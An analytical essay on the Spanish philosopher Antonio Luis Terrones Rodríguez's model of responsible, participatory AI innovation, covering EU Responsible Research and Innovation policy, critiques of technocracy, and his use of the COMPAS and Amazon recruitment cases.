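# Antonio Luis Terrones Rodríguez on responsible research and innovation in artificial intelligence

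## Terrones's writings and the European framework behind them

Antonio Luis Terrones Rodríguez is a Spanish moral philosopher who writes on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). His central claim is that the state, business, universities, the wider community and people who speak for the natural environment should openly deliberate together about what AI is for and how to build it, while the design can still change, instead of leaving experts to decide alone. He calls systems that result from this deliberation and serve human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals "responsible AI" (*inteligencia artificial responsable*, or IAR). These goals are the 17 that United Nations members adopted in 2015 for the period to 2030. His method for developing responsible AI is the "open and responsible innovation model" (*modelo de innovación abierta y responsable*, or MIAR). Much of it comes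 from Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI), a European policy framework under which researchers, firms and the public shape research together while it is under way, so that its results are ethically acceptable and socially desirable.

Terrones studied philosophy at the University of Murcia, took a master's degree in ethics and democracy at the University of Valencia, and then taught at the Pontifical Catholic University of Ecuador in Quito. While teaching there, he worked on a doctoral thesis for Valencia, *Inteligencia artificial responsable. Humanismo tecnológico y ciencia cívica* (Terrones Rodríguez, 2020), which contains the broadest statement of his proposal. In it he asks whether technological design can put human beings back at the centre of AI's development, and whether producing scientific knowledge can also train people in civic and democratic habits. In the abstract, he describes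 the responsibility he has in mind as "participatory and shared".

Terrones received his doctorate in 2021, then did postdoctoral work at Valencia and at the Institute of Philosophy of the CSIC, Spain's national research council. Universidad Loyola's staff page, *Terrones Rodríguez, Antonio Luis*, now lists him as an assistant professor of moral philosophy.

### The texts

Terrones was publishing on AI before he took up RRI. *Inteligencia artificial y ética de la responsabilidad* (Terrones Rodríguez, 2018) is about responsibility. *Deliberación, responsabilidad y prudencia* (Terrones Rodríguez, 2018), published in a Costa Rican journal, proposes deliberation, responsibility and prudence as foundations for an applied ethics of AI.

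Terrones Rodríguez (2020) already presents the innovation model in *Inteligencia artificial, responsabilidad y compromiso cívico y democrático*, an article that the Argentine journal *Revista CTS* received in February 2019 and published in June 2020. He adds the community to the usual trio of state, market and university, but does not discuss RRI by name. He comes closest when he cites a Dutch research council programme, whose title means roughly "socially responsible innovation", as a source of *open* innovation.

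Nine months later, in November 2019, the journal *Cuadernos Salmantinos de Filosofía* received the manuscript of *Modelo de innovación abierta y responsable* (Terrones Rodríguez, 2020), which presents a different version of the model. This version is founded on RRI and adds the natural environment as a fifth party. Terrones arrives at RRI partly through business ethics. Stakeholder theory holds that a company is the concern of everyone who affects it or is affected by it, not only its owners, and he applies this idea to technology. In *Inteligencia artificial responsable y ciencia cívica*, published in the Brazilian journal *Aurora*, Terrones Rodríguez (2020) also uses RRI to support the open laboratory, a public place where citizens and specialists work together on problems and prototypes.

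After his doctorate, Terrones Rodríguez turned towards AI's environmental impact and public trust. *Ética de la responsabilidad y cuidado en un horizonte de inteligencia artificial* (2023) applies an ethics of care to the environmental impact, and *Inteligencia artificial sostenible y quíntuple hélice* (2024) looks for an innovation model to go with it. In *Inteligencia artificial y confianza a través de una comunicación científica comprensible* (2024), he calls for science communication that citizens can follow. He also wrote an article with Marcos Jiménez González, listed by Universidad Loyola, that discusses trustworthy AI through recent films. His newest piece, *Perspectivas éticas aplicadas sobre el campo de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), sorts four writers on AI, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by the moral theory implicit in their work, under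 headings he had already used in his thesis.

| Year | Where it appeared | Country | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Revista CTS* | Argentina | Responsible AI, human rights and the development goals |
| 2020 | *Aurora* | Brazil | Responsible AI, civic science and open laboratories |
| 2020 | *Cuadernos Salmantinos de Filosofía* | Spain | The open and responsible innovation model |
| 2020 | Doctoral thesis, University of Valencia | Spain | The whole proposal, with applications to work, cars, warfare and human enhancement |
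| 2023 | *SCIO* | Spain | Responsibility, care and sustainable AI |
| 2024 | *Éndoxa* | Spain | Trust in AI and science communication |
| 2024 | *Enrahonar* | Spain | Trustworthy AI in films of 2019 to 2023 (with Jiménez González) |
| 2024 | *Areté* | Peru | Sustainable AI and models of innovation |
| 2025 | *Pensamiento* | Spain | Ethical theories implicit in writers on AI |

The journals are all Spanish or Latin American, which fits his career in Quito and Valencia. The most relevant sources on RRI are the Salamanca article, the *Aurora* article and the thesis, which has a section on the framework's dimensions.

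These texts overlap a good deal. Passages on social innovation appear almost word for word in both *Revista CTS* and the Salamanca article, and several section titles in *Aurora* recur in the thesis. It is safer to treat the texts as one argument published several times than as independent studies.

The 2020 articles also report no fieldwork. Terrones describes two of them in their abstracts as bibliographic research, and the one in *Revista CTS* also relies on reading and argument. He did not interview developers, observe a deliberation or test the model on an AI project. When he describes existing citizen laboratories, he relies on their websites and other people's writing about them. Any evidence on how RRI works in practice therefore has to come from other sources.

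### What RRI is

RRI grew out of a long debate over who is responsible for the effects of science. In *Multiplicidad interpretativa en las prácticas de investigación e innovación responsables*, Pansera and Owen begin their account after the Second World War, when Western governments funded basic research on the assumption that everyone would eventually benefit. Scientists largely governed themselves, and regulators intervened only after a market failure, scandal or environmental disaster.

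In 1971 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's Brooks Report put more weight on involving citizens in judging new technologies. By the end of the 1990s policymakers had adopted the "triple helix", a model in which universities, government and industry produce innovation by interacting. According to Pansera and Owen, politicians read it as a call to give market forces a larger part in planning science. The model gives citizens no separate role, and Terrones wants to add one. Meanwhile, scientists had lost much of the public's trust through conflicts over nuclear power, genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology. RRI took shape in the European Union between 2009 and 2012, partly in response to this loss of trust.

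Terrones quotes the 2011 definition by the philosopher René von Schomberg. It describes a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and other members of society become responsive to each other in considering whether the innovation process and the products it brings to market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. This is meant to let technological advances find a proper place in society.

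In both the Salamanca and the *Aurora* articles, though, the quotation from von Schomberg continues after an ellipsis with a sentence about taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten wrote that sentence in a 2013 paper. The misattribution is small, but it hides a difference. Von Schomberg includes marketable products in his definition and seems to expect that the technology will arrive, while stewardship of the future leaves more room for deciding not to go ahead.

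Terrones also adopts the 2013 paper's four dimensions, which are anticipation (thinking ahead about effects), reflexivity (questioning one's own purposes and assumptions), inclusion (involving the people affected) and responsiveness (changing course based on what one learns).

For responsible research and innovation, the European Commission worked with a list of policy areas. Pansera and Owen count five: ethics, open access to research, gender equality, public engagement, and science education and communication. Rodríguez and Urueña (2025) also include governance in *Innovación y democratización en la política de CTI "responsable"*.

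An AI laboratory could do something in each of the five areas on the list without meeting the four dimensions. It could publish its papers openly, pass an ethics review, hire more women, hold open days and send speakers to schools, all without giving anyone outside a say in what it builds. Inclusion and responsiveness require that outsiders take part and that the project can change as a result. Rodríguez and Urueña make a similar complaint, that the list reduces RRI to a closed set of procedures. Terrones therefore needs the dimensions, and he builds on them in the Salamanca article.

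But the dimensions have no settled meaning either. Pansera and Owen (the same Owen who co-wrote the 2013 paper) compared reports on 23 research and funding organisations in 12 countries, including China, Brazil, Norway and the United States. The reports drew on policy documents and interviews with scientists and officials. Pansera and Owen identified three broad stories about responsibility. In the first, responsible science helps with large social problems such as environmental damage. In the second, responsibility means integrity and excellence, under rules that academics set for themselves. The third is about winning back a public that has lost faith in experts.

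People who hold these views can all use the word "responsible" while wanting incompatible things. A scientist who equates responsibility with research integrity has no obvious reason to involve citizens in designing an AI system. Terrones cannot settle that dispute by appealing to RRI, so he has to argue for participation himself.

### Innovation and democratisation in EU policy

RRI was officially part of Horizon 2020, the EU's research and innovation programme for 2014 to 2020. The Commission described it there as societal actors working together throughout the research process so that both the process and its results fit Europeans' values, needs and expectations.

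Terrones mostly takes this at face value. His *Aurora* article starts from one of Horizon 2020's stated challenges, "inclusive, innovative and reflective societies". He also praises AI4EU as a first step towards democratising knowledge about AI. This Horizon 2020 consortium set out in January 2019 to build a shared European AI platform.

The next programme, Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027), replaced RRI with Open Science. The term usually refers to free access to data and results, intended to make research more efficient, reproducible and transparent. In some texts, the Commission writes more broadly of opening research to society as a whole. Open access therefore remained well established under the new programme, while public participation remained more as an aspiration.

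Rodríguez and Urueña, two philosophers at the University of the Basque Country, interpret this history as a conflict between two principles. Policy is responsible under the "principle of innovation" if it steers research towards competitiveness, strategic autonomy and the fast deployment of technology, and under the "principle of democratisation" to the degree that it opens the purposes, methods and results of research to public debate. They find both principles in the EU's documents, with much more weight on innovation.

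Rodríguez and Urueña argue that the kind of participation the Commission sought serves mainly to manage resistance and ease acceptance, and gives people little real share in deciding where technology goes. Their best evidence is what the Commission hoped participation would achieve. In 2013 it wanted RRI to make science more attractive and to increase society's appetite for innovation. In 2021 it wanted citizens to help design new solutions so that society would adopt them.

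The emphasis on innovation has, if anything, grown. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He blamed strict, precautionary regulation for part of Europe's weakness against the United States and China. He wanted Europe to worry less about restraining AI and more about how to benefit from it.

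Draghi finds risk regulation too heavy, but Rodríguez and Urueña note that supporters of a demanding RRI are also unhappy with it, because they find it too narrow. A law such as the EU's AI Act sorts systems by the harm they might do, which leaves little room to ask whose expectations a system serves or who benefits. It is also poorly suited to less tangible worries, such as people's growing dependence on systems whose workings they cannot inspect.

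Rodríguez and Urueña worked mainly from strategy papers and programme texts, which are good evidence of the Commission's aims but much weaker evidence of what happened inside funded projects. For practice, they rely on other researchers, who report that many initiatives were superficial or fragmentary. According to Rodríguez and Urueña, the more radical readings of RRI and Open Science tended to be watered down into tools for competitiveness. They attribute this only partly to outside pressures, because the Commission had offered a modest version alongside the ambitious one from the beginning.

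This is awkward for Terrones because his model depends on the ambitious version. If the public deliberates only so that it will accept AI more readily, it has not decided anything about AI. The timing was also poor. His fullest treatments of RRI date from 2020, the last year of Horizon 2020. In his 2024 *Areté* article he still introduces RRI through that programme's "Science with and for Society" strand, although Horizon Europe was already in its fourth year.

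## What Terrones criticises in the way AI is developed

Terrones begins his case for public participation by criticising who makes the decisions about AI. He argues that a small group of companies, officials and researchers holds the knowledge about AI, that faith in science makes this seem natural, and that when a system does harm, it is hard to find anyone who will take responsibility. He makes this argument in *Revista CTS* and expands it in the thesis.

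### Knowledge as the property of a few

Terrones Rodríguez concedes that closed innovation, in which a firm develops its ideas in-house, was long the most successful approach in business. But he thinks both closed innovation and the triple helix of state, market and university assume that one group can monopolise the knowledge in a field. Knowledge now moves through networks of all kinds, so he finds it odd to think that one working group already has every idea it needs.

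The argument so far is that outsiders know useful things, which developers will miss if they ignore them. Terrones also argues on democratic grounds that people outside the laboratories want a say in projects that affect their lives, and should have one. A company that accepts only the first argument could hire a few doctors or teachers as consultants and stop there. Terrones's model depends on the second, because only that argument gives a say to people who will live with a system's consequences but have no special knowledge to offer.

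Terrones is too quick to equate closed innovation with the triple helix, which is a model of cooperation between institutions. He also lists six critical attitudes towards the triple helix, taken from a doctoral thesis by Urra Canales, but not all of them support his argument. Some come from academics who worry about their autonomy or about basic science, and who presumably want universities to be less open to outsiders. Only one, which concerns disdain for social problems, civil society and developing countries, has much to do with the absence of the public.

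### Scientism and technocracy

Terrones says people put up with this because of scientism, which the philosopher Gerard Radnitzky defined as the dogmatic belief that science is the only kind of knowledge worthy of the name. In its popular form, it is the belief that science will eventually solve all our important problems. Terrones calls the technological version "technicism". His example is Kurzweil, who expects technology to find remedies for disease and climate change once we reach the "singularity", when people merge with machines far more intelligent than they are. On this view, the best policy is to leave engineers alone, because they will correct their own mistakes.

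The political result is technocracy, in which technology comes to set the goals, politicians merely manage, and it no longer seems to make sense to ask what the goals are for. In *Aurora*, Terrones Rodríguez quotes the writer Jordi Pigem, who argues that technocracy looks efficient in the short term and in measurable areas, but leads to negligence in the longer term because it overlooks everything else.

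Terrones gives the example of a system for selecting job applicants. People decide whether it should simply maximise profit or also take broader human considerations into account, and the choice is theirs even if it ends up in a technical specification.

Terrones Rodríguez's evidence against scientism is less convincing. In the thesis, he cites a 2018 warning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as proof that blind faith in technological progress has been bad for the planet. That may be so, but the panel is a body of experts. Its warning is a reason not to trust technology to fix everything, but if anything it supports listening to scientists.

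### Who answers for a large network

For the third step, Terrones turns to the philosopher Antonio Diéguez, who wrote in 1993 that demands for responsibility get lost in the "hurricane" of technological progress. Everyone in the chain of decisions can pass the burden up or down. Diéguez gives four causes, which Terrones Rodríguez sets out more fully in the thesis than in the article:

- Technical systems are so complex that it is hard to trace an effect back to a cause.
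- Teams do the work, often spread across a research group, a company that pays for it, a university department and a government body.
- Societies change quickly, which makes consequences hard to predict.
- Under technocracy, nobody questions the goals in the first place.

Terrones also criticises instrumental reason, an idea from Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno of the Frankfurt School. This is reasoning about the best means to an end without examining the end. Terrones thinks it hides the assumptions behind AI projects, so the people working on them don't see that there is anything to be responsible for.

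With AI, it is also hard to separate the programmers' contribution from the system's own. The thesis gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero, whose programmers did not supply every instruction and could not always predict what it would do.

I expect a critic would ask whether Terrones's remedy makes this worse. If responsibility disappears because too many parties share a project, bringing in the community and representatives of the natural environment (the quintuple helix) adds more parties. The answer depends on what "responsibility" means. More people may well take better care over what a system will do. But if it later injures someone, the victim needs to know whom to sue, and shared deliberation does not settle that. Terrones mostly means taking care, while much of Diéguez's diagnosis is about who is answerable for harm.

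### Against both optimists and pessimists

Terrones thinks Kurzweil's optimism is too risky because it entrusts the future to experts whom nobody checks. But he also rejects the views of three critics of technology. Martin Heidegger thought that modern technology leads us to treat nature as a stock of resources to exploit. Jacques Ellul described a technical system that develops by its own logic, with human beings as cogs. Lewis Mumford distinguished technology that serves life and is compatible with democracy from authoritarian technology that serves power, which he thought had become dominant.

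Terrones Rodríguez objects that such pessimism makes people passive. Optimists think the experts have AI under control and pessimists think nobody can control it, so both leave citizens with nothing to do. Terrones follows Diéguez in looking for changes that all members of society can establish democratically.

This objection concerns the effects of pessimism and doesn't show that the pessimists are wrong. If Ellul is right that the technical system is beyond human control, a citizens' meeting won't change its course. Terrones needs some evidence that the public can steer technology, but he offers none here. His own account of technocracy, in which technology imposes its own goals, is also very close to Ellul's. Mumford seems a poor fit for the group, since his first kind of technology is roughly what Terrones wants.

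### Four political stances and a fifth

Terrones next looks for a political position. Sarewitz and Karas (2007), in *Policy Implications of Technologies for Cognitive Enhancement*, wrote up a workshop that Arizona State University and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, had held the year before. They described four stances:

| Stance | Main belief | What government should do |
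|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Individuals should judge for themselves which technologies to use | Protect competition and innovation, and inform consumers |
| Managed technological optimism | Technology promises great benefits, but the market alone won't deliver them fairly | Support innovation, manage risk and make sure that public debate includes marginalised groups |
| Managed technological skepticism | Quality of life depends more on institutions than on technology | Pursue social goals directly, and regulate or hold back technology where necessary |
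| Human essentialism | There is a human essence, from God or from nature, that nobody should modify | Restrict research that threatens it |

The workshop was about enhancing human mental abilities with drugs, implants, genetic engineering and computer aids. The *Revista CTS* article describes it as a discussion of AI's influence on human cognition, but the thesis correctly refers to cognitive technology. The stances carry over to AI reasonably well, except for essentialism, which is mainly about altering human beings.

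Terrones finds scepticism the most acceptable of the four because it insists on government regulation. The sceptics in the original report wanted, among other things, several years of national public discussion before any new research commitments, and an independent body to assess social effects. But Terrones worries that too much regulation could erode basic democratic principles. In the thesis, he adds that sceptics might drift towards essentialism to justify some of their rules. He doesn't say which regulations would be excessive or how they would damage democracy, so it is hard to judge how serious the danger is.

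He therefore proposes a fifth stance, based on technological humanism (keeping human beings at the centre of technology), the principle of responsibility and other philosophical ideas that could guide democratic politics. This adds less as policy than it might seem, because Sarewitz and Karas had already given democratic discussion a central place in both of their "managed" stances (Terrones drops the word "managed" from the names). Their optimists also share his wariness of regulation, which they consider too blunt and slow, and put more trust in continuing debate among government, business and non-governmental organisations. Terrones's position looks to me like a mixture of the two middle stances with a philosophical justification added.

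Terrones borrows a distinction from the philosopher Miguel Ángel Quintanilla. In a "minimal" technological democracy, citizens have a right to technical knowledge and expert advice, and to take part in decisions about how society *uses* technology in matters of public interest. In a "full" one, they also take part in designing, evaluating and controlling it. Terrones's model fits the full version. The difference matters for AI because citizens in a minimal democracy might vote on whether the police use facial recognition but have no influence over what the system's developers build.

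Quintanilla's minimal version also has a rule against turning a question into a political problem when a sound, tested technical solution exists. The rule seems sensible, but someone has to decide when a solution is sound enough, and if only experts decide, they regain their monopoly.

### Are the rival proposals "weak"?

Terrones discusses two earlier proposals for responsible AI, one by the Dutch computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the other in the 2018 Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI. He considers both a valuable first step but calls them "weak". In his view, they lack a solid philosophical foundation and a concrete setting for deliberation, and they pay too little attention to human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals.

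In the thesis, Terrones summarises Dignum's proposal as having three pillars. Society must prepare for AI through education, codes of conduct and debate about regulation. AI systems must be able to act on human values and justify their actions by those values. The people involved in developing AI and those affected by it must take part. Dignum also wants analysis, design and implementation to include deliberation about likely effects, the values at stake and the moral approach to build in.

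Dignum's proposal thus includes a good deal of deliberation, although Terrones says it neglects it. His narrower complaint, that Dignum names no place or mechanism for deliberation, is fairer. But his *Revista CTS* article doesn't name any either. He proposes the open laboratory as one only in *Aurora* and the thesis.

The Declaration is stronger than he suggests. The Université de Montréal prepared it through a public consultation, with workshops in which citizens and specialists discussed a draft. This was a concrete setting for deliberation, though a single consultation doesn't give developers a place to discuss later difficult systems. Terrones himself describes the Declaration as an invitation to the public to deliberate with technologists and policymakers. He complains that it pays too little attention to the development goals, but the principles he lists include sustainable development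 and democratic participation. He also says that there are eleven principles but lists ten, which is the correct number.

Terrones Rodríguez's own sources are evidence against his complaint about the development goals. Dignum contributed to the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and in *Aurora* he quotes their statement that AI can help to achieve the goals. The guidelines came out too late for the *Revista CTS* manuscript, but he repeats the complaint in his thesis of September 2020.

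The charge of missing philosophy has more merit. The Declaration states principles without basing them on a moral theory, whereas Terrones draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas for his. I'm not sure this is a defect in a public declaration, though, since people who disagree about moral theory can often agree that privacy matters. In discussing Dignum, Terrones relies on papers from 2017 and 2018, but her 2019 book, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, includes a chapter on ethical theories and decision-making.

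Dignum's second pillar calls for machines that can reason with human values. Terrones argues in the thesis that attempts to create artificial moral agents rest on dogmatic assumptions, and that responsibility should guide the people who make the technology. This disagreement is more interesting, and would have made a stronger criticism than "weak".

### The criminal-risk example

Terrones uses software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend as an example of how AI can threaten human rights. He writes that the news organisation ProPublica examined a tool that the company Northpointe used for parole decisions on about 35,000 federal convicts, and that the researchers Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp found higher average scores for black people than for white people. The thesis contains the same account.

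It merges two separate studies. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes both:

| | ProPublica's study | Skeem and Lowenkamp's study |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | COMPAS, sold by Northpointe | Post Conviction Risk Assessment, developed by the federal courts |
| People | More than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida | About 34,000 federal offenders |
| Use | Mainly deciding whether to release people before trial | Deciding how closely to supervise people after release |
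| Finding | Different kinds of error for black and white defendants | Higher average scores for black offenders, which the authors did not attribute to bias |

Terrones supports a claim about racial bias with a finding whose authors concluded that bias was not the explanation. A higher average score for one group doesn't by itself show bias, because the groups may differ in how often they reoffend, or at least in how often the police rearrest them.

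ProPublica's own results are much better evidence. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, against 28% of black defendants. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the investigation helped increase interest and research in algorithmic fairness.

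But a medium or high COMPAS score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. The two results are compatible because black defendants in the sample reoffended at a higher rate overall, about 51% against 39%. When the rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, no score can mean the same thing for both groups and also make both kinds of error equally often for each.

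Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and they can't settle that with statistics. Terrones argues that technical work hides value choices like this one, and the correct version of the example supports him better than the one he published. It shows that the experts' training gives them no special authority over the choice, though not that the public would choose well by deliberating.

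Terrones instead concludes from the case, and from Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, that developers need better training data. Data quality does matter here, since ProPublica counted new arrests, which are an imperfect record of new crimes, and it cites researchers who suspected that bias in the justice system could distort the measurement of reoffending. But better data would remove the conflict between the two kinds of fairness only if it showed that the groups reoffend at the same rate or made the predictions perfect.

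He advises developers to keep sensitive information such as race and gender in the data so that they can find discrimination and correct it. ProPublica's work supports his point about finding discrimination, because its reporters needed the sheriff's office's records of each defendant's race to compare the groups. Terrones Rodríguez admits in the thesis that collecting such data may conflict with data protection law, and suggests that an open laboratory could work out what to do case by case.

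## How the proposed model uses the four dimensions of RRI

Terrones Rodríguez proposes the open and responsible innovation model (MIAR) as an alternative to expert-led development. In the Salamanca article, the model combines the four dimensions of RRI with technology assessment and the quintuple helix. The thesis has nearly the same text, with "AI" in several places where the article has "technology". The model is therefore a general method, and apart from a few examples, nothing in it depends on how AI systems work.

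### The four dimensions

Terrones takes the dimensions from the 2013 paper by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten and gives each a paragraph or two.

| Dimension | What it demands | Who acts | What it should yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Exploring possible and desirable futures, and separating the plausible from the implausible | Researchers and public institutions | Early warnings |
| Reflexivity | Examining the power of a technology and the values behind it | Researchers and stakeholders, who deliberate on standards and codes of conduct | Exposure of the belief that technology is neutral |
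| Inclusion | Bringing in affected people who normally have no part in running science | Government agencies at every level, which should create places for deliberation | Legitimacy and better-informed decisions |
| Responsiveness | Changing direction as needs, public values and circumstances change | "Innovation systems" in general | Corrected courses of action |

The last row is the weak one because "an innovation system" doesn't specify who should act. *Towards a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Owen, 2014) describes a framework that links the other three dimensions to responsiveness at the personal, institutional and political levels. On that reading, anticipation, reflexivity and deliberation matter because somebody then acts on them. Terrones's word for the dimension, *sensibilidad*, is closer to "sensitivity", and a company can be sensitive to criticism without changing anything.

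Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten drew on a concrete case, SPICE, a British geoengineering project whose researchers wanted to test equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground. The research council funding it made the test conditional on a "stage-gate", a review in which an independent panel checked the team's preparations against five criteria, including whether the team had ways of finding out what the public thought. The panel wanted more work, the council postponed the test, and the team later cancelled it, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. Terrones has no equivalent of the stage-gate. In the thesis, he reprints the 2013 paper's table of techniques for each dimension without discussing them.

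Terrones also narrows reflexivity. In the 2013 paper, it includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge and accepting that other people may frame the problem differently. He mostly wants it to expose claims of neutrality, but a developer could admit that a system embodies values without doubting that they are the right ones.

For inclusion, Terrones lists open laboratories, forums, stakeholder associations, conferences, seminars and surveys. These differ in who takes part and how much say they have. People who answer a survey can't change the questions, and most people at a scientific conference are scientists. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten borrowed criteria for judging such exercises, including how early the organisers consult people, how diverse the group is, and how seriously and continuously it discusses the issue. Terrones needs similar criteria, because without them a company could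 claim to have met the demand for inclusion by sending out a questionnaire.

### What Terrones adds

Terrones's main philosophical addition is Hans Jonas's "heuristic of fear". Jonas argued that modern technology can do irreversible damage to people who don't yet exist, so we should imagine the worst outcomes to learn what we need to protect. He thought a bad forecast should count for more than a good one when the stakes are that high. Terrones connects this with early warning, and quotes Jonas's call for a "comparative futurology", a science of hypothetical prediction. As an example, Terrones gives *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report in which specialists worked out how criminals, states and others might misuse AI.

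The second addition is dialogic ethics, which Terrones Rodríguez takes largely from Jürgen Habermas and the Valencia philosopher Domingo García-Marzá. It holds that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a fair discussion. In the thesis, he lists some of the conditions for such a discussion: equal rights to take part, no coercion, and the inclusion of everyone affected. Participants can keep their own interests but must look for a wider interest that includes other people's. *Civic ethics as a normative framework for responsible research and innovation*, by Lozano and Monsonís-Payá, also examines whether discourse ethics can supply RRI's moral foundation.

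Terrones uses stakeholder theory to say who should join the discussion. He follows the philosopher Elsa González Esteban, who thinks that a company's stakeholders have expectations of each other that go beyond legal contracts, and that the company should satisfy the legitimate ones.

These additions don't fit together as easily as Terrones suggests. Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity's future limits what people may decide, while dialogic ethics covers only how they decide it. If a fair and inclusive meeting accepted a small risk of catastrophe for a large benefit, Jonas would still object. Terrones doesn't say in the Salamanca article whether Jonas's rule or the meeting's decision should prevail.

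Stakeholder theory may also make the model less inclusive than RRI at its most ambitious. *La anticipación en la búsqueda de una innovación responsable* (Urueña López, 2022) ranks approaches to responsibility by how much they open to debate, and places those that consult stakeholders below those that include all social actors. A business can usually list its employees, suppliers and customers, but an AI system may affect people who have never dealt with its developer, and some of them won't know that the system exists.

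### Reflection and evaluation

Terrones says the model works through a continuous exercise of "reflection→evaluation", which should balance the performance laboratories pursue against the effects of their research. He presumably means that people first ask what a technology is for and whose values it serves, then assess its likely effects, and return to the first questions with what they have learned. He doesn't spell out these steps, or say how often the cycle should run or what result would stop a project.

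For the evaluation half, Terrones turns to technology assessment, which studies a technology's wider effects to guide decisions about it. He says that disasters such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger showed the need for careful assessment, but these happened between 1979 and 1986, after the 1972 law that created the United States Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The early motives were different, and the list he takes from the philosopher Armin Grunwald includes worries about technocracy and public conflict over technology.

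Following Gemma Muñoz-Alonso López, he distinguishes two approaches:

- *Reactive assessment* belongs to the American tradition of the 1970s. Analysts identify a technology's unwanted social effects and inform the people who make decisions. In practice they came to rely on comparing risks, costs and benefits.
- *Constructive assessment* takes place during development. Developers and the people affected look at social problems together and keep searching for answers while the design can still change.

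According to Terrones, the reactive approach narrowed from assessing impacts to assessing risks. Rodríguez explains in *Desarrollos y límites de la innovación responsable* that risk assessment covers the probability, size and cause of accidents and of harm to health and the environment. Technology assessment also covers social, economic and cultural questions. A recruitment program that works as intended and injures nobody might pass such a risk assessment while changing who gets hired.

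Terrones builds on constructive assessment, using four features set out by Arie Rip, one of its founders. Developers should anticipate effects during design, include more social actors, keep adapting as everyone learns, and reflect on how technology and society shape each other. These features are nearly the same as the four dimensions of RRI, which is unsurprising because Urueña López traces responsible innovation partly to an American framework that grew out of criticism of constructive assessment. Terrones has therefore combined two versions of the same idea, and Rip's features don't supply the decision procedure that the four dimensions lack.

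Terrones's sources disagree about the purpose of assessment. He quotes Muñoz-Alonso López's definition, in which reducing a technology's bad effects and increasing its good ones helps society accept it. But he also approves of the management scholar Audley Genus, who wants citizens to deliberate on design and thinks assessment should do more than win acceptance and minimise conflict. Only Genus's view fits Terrones's argument that the public should share in the decision.

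The constructive approach is also in tension with Jonas's heuristic of fear. Terrones prefers this approach to an assessment preoccupied with harm, but the heuristic deliberately puts harm first. He could use the heuristic to decide which projects need the closest attention and constructive assessment to shape the ones that go ahead, but he doesn't make this division himself.

### The ethical checklist

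The most usable part of the model is a list of nine subjects that Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson drew up in 2006 for what they called ethical technology assessment:

1. Dissemination and use of information
2. Control, influence and power
3. Effects on patterns of social contact
4. Privacy
5. Sustainability
6. Human reproduction
7. Gender, minorities and justice
8. International relations
9. Effects on human values

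Terrones treats the list as an early-warning system. It is useful because it alerts developers to issues they might otherwise overlook. An engineer building a companion chatbot would probably think of privacy, but might not think of social contact until reading the third item.

The items are only topics to consider, though. A developer learns to consider justice, but not how much unequal treatment is too much or what to do if protecting privacy makes discrimination harder to detect. The list would be little more than a formality if developers used it only once and on their own. Palm and Hansson wanted a continuing dialogue with developers instead of a single inspection, which suits Terrones's loop.

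### An illustration: Amazon's recruitment tool

Terrones discusses the recruitment program that Amazon abandoned but doesn't apply the four dimensions to it. The application below illustrates how the model might work and is not his own analysis.

Reuters reported the case in October 2018. In 2014, Amazon engineers began building a program to score job applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the program was biased against women applying for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers corrected for these terms but couldn't be sure that the program wouldn't penalise others, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

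*Anticipation* would have taken little effort here. Before training anything, the team could have counted the men and women in its data and asked what a program would learn by imitating past decisions. The seventh item on Palm and Hansson's list directly concerns this question.

With *reflexivity*, the team would have questioned its target, the star rating. The rating, which looked like a measure of merit, partly measured how much applicants resembled people who had done well under Amazon's earlier hiring. The team might also have asked whether it wanted to automate the ranking of people at all.

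*Inclusion* is harder because the people with most at stake are future applicants, whom nobody can identify yet. Recruiters, women engineers and employee representatives would be easy to invite, but organisations such as women's professional associations would have to speak for future applicants. These associations might have spotted the problem with women's colleges early. They might also have opposed the whole project, in which case Amazon would have had little reason to keep inviting them.

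As for *responsiveness*, Amazon tested the program, tried to repair it and eventually gave it up, all without public deliberation. Ordinary internal testing found the fault, so the case supports Terrones less than it first appears to. Participation could still have brought an earlier warning and a debate about the tool's purpose. It would also have told applicants that the tool existed, which they instead learned from journalists more than a year after the project ended.

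The case supports Terrones's advice to keep sensitive variables such as gender in the data. Deleting a column marked "gender" would not have helped, since the program could infer gender from other words, and a tester who doesn't know which applicants are women can't compare their scores with men's. But developers could follow this advice in two ways. They could keep gender in a separate file and use it only to check the results, or they could let the program use it when scoring people. Terrones's argument about finding bias justifies keeping the separate file, but letting the program use gender needs a further argument, because a program that is given an applicant's gender can discriminate by it directly.

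### OpenAI as an example

In 2020, Terrones Rodríguez cited OpenAI as a clear example of the new way of doing research. He described it as a non-profit research company working on AI that benefits humanity, and said it was gradually adopting more mechanisms for transparency and participation.

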